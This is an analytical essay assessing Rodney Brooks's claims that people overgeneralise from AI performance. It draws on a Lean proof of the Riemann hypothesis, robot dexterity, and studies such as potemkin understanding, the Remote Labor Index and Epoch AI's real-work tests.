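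On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function can equal zero, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

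Neither result can be a copy. Four-fifths of the 2014 captioner's top captions appeared word for word in its training set, but no one had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to repeat. The Lean checker also rejects steps that sound plausible but don't follow. "Cannot reason at all" was therefore wrong about what such systems would be able to do by 2026, on any definition of reasoning based on the work produced.

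Brooks could fall back on a definition based on process. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI doesn't think or reason as humans do, and that may well be true of a system that produces 17 million lines of Lean. But Brooks refused the word because he thought using it would lead to bad predictions. By November 2026, refusing it had led to bad predictions too, since anyone who took his 2024 statement literally would have given Claude no chance with the Riemann hypothesis.

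He could also point to the people and tools around the model. Alpöge guided the approach, which fits the second law, and Lean is as strict a box as anyone could build. But this does more to explain why we can trust the result than how anyone found it. A checker that rejects bad steps still can't supply good ones, and Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

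In 2023 Brooks allowed that original work might come from "some other sort of engine" attached to a GPT. Current models do have something extra, since their makers also train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. That makes the wording of his 2023 essay defensible, but it does little to defend his blanket statement about LLMs a year later.

Brooks's best reply is to drop the claim about reasoning and keep the one about competence. In the 2024 essay he called chess a closed world, with no uncertainty and no surprise pieces, and contrasted it with roads, where a driver may meet a tornado or a sheet of styrofoam. Mathematics is similarly closed because its rules are fixed and a machine can check the answers, so success there is little evidence that the same model could cope with a crowded street or a frightened patient. I find nothing in the 2026 proofs that counts against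 this.

But the comparison with chess has limits. Chess programs won by brute-force search. A counterexample found with an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, and the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. A chess program can also only play chess, while Claude can write software and answer questions about photographs. Brooks wrote in 2023 that an AI program's competence may be "extraordinarily narrow", but that description does not fit Claude, even though its competence may have surprising gaps.

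Brooks's emphasis had changed by then. Twelve days before the Riemann proof, he wrote in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* that neural networks and reinforcement learning were having "tremendous success after success". He now warned that the methods might stop working on new problems, as steam power did. Steam transformed one industry after another for nearly two centuries, but it was the wrong technology for aeroplanes and rockets. He said nobody knows when current machine learning will reach that point, or how far it can go first. This claim is much more cautious than the one about reasoning, and the proofs don't contradict it.

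### Robots and hands

In the 2023 essay, Brooks also predicted that no viable robotics application would make meaningful use of "the serious power of GPTs" before 2030. Commands to a robot have to fit the real world, and he thought a GPT's words had no connection to it. A robot taking orders from a GPT would be like a person trying to understand Klingon from its sounds alone.

Engineers have since made some of that connection by training multimodal models further on recordings of robots at work, so that the models output movements as well as words. Google DeepMind announced one such model, Gemini Robotics, in March 2025. It links words to camera images and to a robot arm's next movements, which at least weakens the Klingon comparison, but it is still a laboratory system and not yet a viable application.

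The humanoid robots on offer in 2025 did little to refute Brooks. In January 2026 he wrote that people remotely controlled the robots in every live demonstration of manipulation, and that the companies also planned to rely on remote operators in customers' homes. He quoted Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics, who said his company was still working out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work". In July Brooks dismissed the videos of robots in homes as "humanoid theater", filmed on sets with wide, clear walkways and no people around. Brooks has a stake in the argument because his company Robust.AI sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, but Velagapudi has the opposite interest because his company is developing a humanoid.

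Driverless taxis are a harder case for Brooks. A reader of the 2023 essay objected that language models combined with large vision models were the most likely way to solve autonomous driving. In December 2025 Waymo said it had used Gemini to train a part of its driving system that helps interpret rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. If that is a meaningful use, the prediction has already failed. Brooks could answer that Waymo's cars carried passengers before they had this part, and it's unclear from his wording whether this use counts. He has also softened the prediction. In a 2024 interview reposted by AndroGuider (*MIT Robotics Pioneer Rodney Brooks Thinks People Are Vastly Overestimating Generative AI*, 2024), he said that spoken language might be useful for robots caring for old people at home, though the hard part of getting a robot to do things was control.

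Brooks's case is strongest for robot hands. The companies Figure and Tesla planned to teach humanoids dexterity from video of people doing tasks, following earlier successes in training networks on huge amounts of data. Brooks replied that speech recognition, image labelling and LLMs all depended on ways of recording and processing sound, pictures and text that people had developed long before. Nobody has an equivalent for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and video records none of what they detect.

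He supported this with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, although she could still see everything. Brooks also objected that the companies were teaching their systems the wrong thing. The systems learn which movement to make for each set of sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

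The match experiment shows what happens to a person who learned a task with touch and then lost it, but one reader pointed out that a machine might learn the same task from other sensors. Brooks replied that he objected only to relying on ordinary cameras alone. Another reader noted that sceptics had once made a similar argument about language, claiming that a machine could never master it from text because words refer to things outside the text. LLMs mastered it anyway, which Brooks admits in the same essay astonished him. The best answer to this objection came from the same reader, who added that the internet already held an enormous amount of text but holds nothing comparable for the movements and forces of hands.

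Some researchers are now trying to collect that data. Brooks described a device built by a group at MIT that lets a person's hand move a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away, while sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record what it touches. He called this a step beyond video but still a long way from human dexterity. In September 2025 he predicted that it would be more than ten years before humanoids with even minimal dexterity were used profitably.

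## Tests of the inference from performance to competence, 2020 to 2026

Brooks had no experimental evidence for his claim that people judge machines by a rule learned from people. Researchers have since measured what people infer from a machine's answers, and tested whether a machine that does one task well can also do the related tasks people would expect of it.

### What people expect after seeing one answer

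Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements in an online survey. Participants read a test question and estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer it correctly. They then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 existing tests on subjects such as mathematics, literature, law and logic puzzles.

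People did not revise their estimates for most random pairs of questions. To find the pairs that did change estimates, the team trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the responses. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. A rule based only on whether the first answer was correct was right 60% of the time. People therefore generalise from a machine's answers in fairly consistent ways.

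People also seem to react more to failure than to success. Over random pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their expectations after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. A correct answer to an easy question about colour was unlikely to change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

This partly supports Brooks. People do infer wider ability from a single answer, and they lower their estimates after a failure, as in his hardware store example. But they are more selective than he suggests, and the survey doesn't show where the rule they use comes from. To find that out, the team would have needed a second group who believed a person had written the answers.

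Some of the inferences failed badly. Meta's Llama 2 correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on. People who saw a correct answer to that question became more confident of a correct answer to a second one, which Llama 2 got wrong. The second question asked which of two narrators had done something clearly wrong, one who had stuck a knife in a man's heart or one who had taken away a son's games for skipping school.

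Vafa and colleagues also wanted to know which models people can judge best, since these need not be the most capable ones. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with single-variable problems too, and may get a higher share of wrong answers than someone who gives the first model only arithmetic.

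To compare real models, the team scored each prediction as

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where b is BERT's estimate of a person's confidence that the model will answer correctly, y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and α sets how much more the wrong answers count than the right ones. They averaged this over 500 pairs of questions and divided by the highest average that perfect predictions would have earned for that model. With α at 1, which suits someone who will use a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569. With α at 99, for someone who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379. The best was 0.392, for a much smaller and weaker model called Alpaca.

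When α is 99, wrong answers account for nearly the whole score, so the score roughly measures how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. GPT-4's score means people gave it a slightly better than 60% chance of being right on those questions. GPT-4 probably came last because it gets more questions right, so people who see its answers trust it more, including on the questions it gets wrong.

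The gap between best and worst was only 0.013, though, and dividing by the highest possible average gives a model no credit for making fewer mistakes. The result shows that GPT-4's mistakes were a little harder to predict, but not that a cautious user would suffer more of them.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why exams work for people. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can expose a mistake. For example, someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

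The team put this formally. An interpretation f of a concept is a rule that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation f that a person might actually hold,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S ⟹ f = f*

A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person could answer correctly only by understanding the concept. An LLM might interpret the concept in a way no person would, so it could answer every question in the set correctly and still misunderstand the concept. The team called this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages. Brooks's Frisbee caption fits the definition well.

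To see how common this is, the team asked seven LLMs to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The team then tested whether they could use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the time on each of two tasks, producing a new example under set constraints and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The reported failure rate for judging whether an example fitted was 55%, but this is double the models' actual error rate of about 28%, because the team scaled the rate so that pure guessing would score 100%.

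In one case OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The team then asked it to write in that scheme, and it supplied words that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that they didn't. A person who can explain the scheme and tell that two words don't rhyme would normally have chosen another word.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that students often recite definitions they can't apply, and that the study gave no failure rate for people. The writer complained that doubling made the numbers look worse, then halved the results for all three tasks, although the researchers had doubled only one. The writer still accepted that the models had done badly, and guessed that people would fail less often.

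The missing human comparison matters because some tasks were hard for reasons that had little to do with the concept. In game theory, a model might have to fill a three-by-three table with different payoffs so that a specified number of outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Two models failed every game theory task of this kind, but an economics student who understood the concept might also need several attempts. The formal definition is also very strict, since a single wrong answer makes f differ from f*, and even people who know what a haiku is sometimes miscount syllables.

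Another of the team's tests avoids part of this problem by comparing each model with itself. The team asked a model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time. Two models trained to reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so 2% of the time or less. But DeepSeek-R1 failed at producing examples about as often as DeepSeek-V3, an LLM from the same company without that training, and was worse at editing them.

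The models also wrote new questions on exam topics, answered them and graded the answers. Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then graded that answer as incorrect.

The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its failure rates can't be used to judge the models behind the proofs of 2026. The argument about exams doesn't depend on those rates, because a test designed for people can give misleading results for any machine that misunderstands things in ways people don't, however good the machine is.

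### Freelance projects and research tasks

One way around this problem is to give models whole pieces of work and check whether the results are good enough to use. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index, which does this with freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. It has 240 projects, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Human judges compare each result with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

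When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

One of the failures closely resembles the Frisbee case. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model that should have produced it was crude and misshapen. Anyone who saw only the picture would have assumed it came from a proper model.

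The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which would have accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.3% that human judges accepted. To catch a fake like the bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, and agents are still poor at using such programs.

Projects that took people longer were no harder for the models, although longer tasks are harder for them in the mostly software set that METR uses to measure time horizons. Models finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. A job's difficulty for people was therefore a poor guide to whether a model could do it. This is good evidence for Brooks's claim that a machine can have one ability but lack another that accompanies it in people.

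Epoch AI tested six recent models on work its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on this work Fable averaged 82% against the employee standard and Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

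A model can average 82% without meeting the standard on any task, because a report can be mostly right and still need a person to fix it. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. So the models had much of the ability the work required, but they often lacked judgement about which results mattered and whether the work was finished.

These results show that benchmark scores still lead people to expect too much. Models had nearly completed FrontierMath by September 2026, but two months later the best one still fell short of the professional on nearly six in ten freelance projects. The two models that tied on Epoch's index also differed by 17 points on Epoch's own work. An employer who chose between them by benchmark results would have missed this important difference.

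The gap between performance and competence is closing quickly, which is a problem for Brooks's claim about forecasts. Someone who assumed in October 2025 that a model with excellent test scores could do most freelance projects would have been very wrong. The same assumption would still have been wrong in November 2026, but by much less. If the missing abilities arrive this quickly, the Frisbee error mostly distorts judgements about what a machine can do today, and has less effect on forecasts a few years ahead.

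The remaining projects may be harder. Some of the rise also came from better set-ups. In the July tests, each model had up to 24 hours, professional software and a second agent that criticised its work until the result was good enough or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this critic improved the results, so a model tested without it would have looked less capable than it was.

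### When the test is at fault

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that a machine can fail a test because of how the test works, even if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. He used "performance" and "competence" in Chomsky's sense. He was mainly concerned with people underestimating machines, which is the opposite of Brooks's worry.

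He drew a comparison with infants, who apparently drop their toys because they can't control their hands well, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists show them an object floating without support, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall.

Firestone proposed three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine a human limitation, give people a machine's limitation, or adapt the task to each. An example of the first is a study by Elsayed and colleagues of images altered to fool neural networks. People usually can't see such alterations, so the networks' mistakes had seemed to show that networks see very differently from us. The team put a simulated human retina in front of the networks and looked for alterations that still fooled them. These alterations also made a cat look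 more like a dog to people, at least when they saw the image only briefly.

The second kind of test concerns the meaningless images in Brooks's Oxford lecture that a network had confidently misclassified. Zhou and Firestone showed people similar images and had them choose from the labels available to the network. People agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. The network must pick a label and has none for a pattern that looks a bit like a crossword puzzle but isn't one, so its choice may be less strange than it appears. The choice still doesn't show that the network knows what a crossword puzzle is.

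Some failures persist even when the test is fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. All of them performed at or near chance, and the best network had still not learned one of the problems after a million examples, though people learned it from six. The test was fair in that the networks had only two possible answers, the pictures were simple, and even ducklings can manage similar tasks. Firestone concluded that these networks really lacked the ability. He limited this conclusion to networks of that design, which was sensible because a failure by one kind of network doesn't show what another kind can learn.

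Critics can also measure machines against an inflated idea of human competence, a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Buckner, 2019). The haiku and game theory tests are open to this objection because nobody measured how often people fail them. The Remote Labor Index uses real human work, but each project comes from a professional in that field, and hardly anyone could match professionals in architecture, audio and animation alike. A score of 41.3% is therefore very high for any one person, although it is low for a replacement workforce.

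### From silly mistakes to "cannot reason"

Brooks made a similar inference from failure in 2023, when he took ChatGPT's mistakes about the table and the car as evidence that GPT models cannot reason. If an adult can't work out whether a smaller car would help, it is reasonable to doubt that they could manage a harder problem of the same kind. But Brooks had warned against generalizing from a machine's success as we would from a person's, and here he generalized from a machine's failure in that way. If a good caption is weak evidence that a machine knows about Frisbees, a silly mistake is also weak evidence that it will fail at a difficult proof.

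Brooks has a good defence, up to a point. He was answering people who thought that ChatGPT's fluency showed something close to general human ability. That claim covers such a wide range of tasks that one clear failure counts heavily against it, though no single success could establish it. Brooks didn't need to assume that machines resemble people in order to point out a case where ChatGPT plainly differed from them.

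The table example also holds up fairly well by Firestone's standards. The question was in plain text, the medium ChatGPT was built for, and ChatGPT didn't have to choose from a short list of answers. Smith's follow-up question gave it another chance, but it answered wrongly again. The test is therefore harder to blame here than in the case of the baby and the toy. A thorough test would still have included many rewordings of the problem and prompts to work through it in steps, because two questions in one conversation can't show whether an ability is missing or unreliable.

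This defence covers only the ChatGPT of early 2023. Brooks had to base his claim about every "GPT-n" on his view of how such models work.
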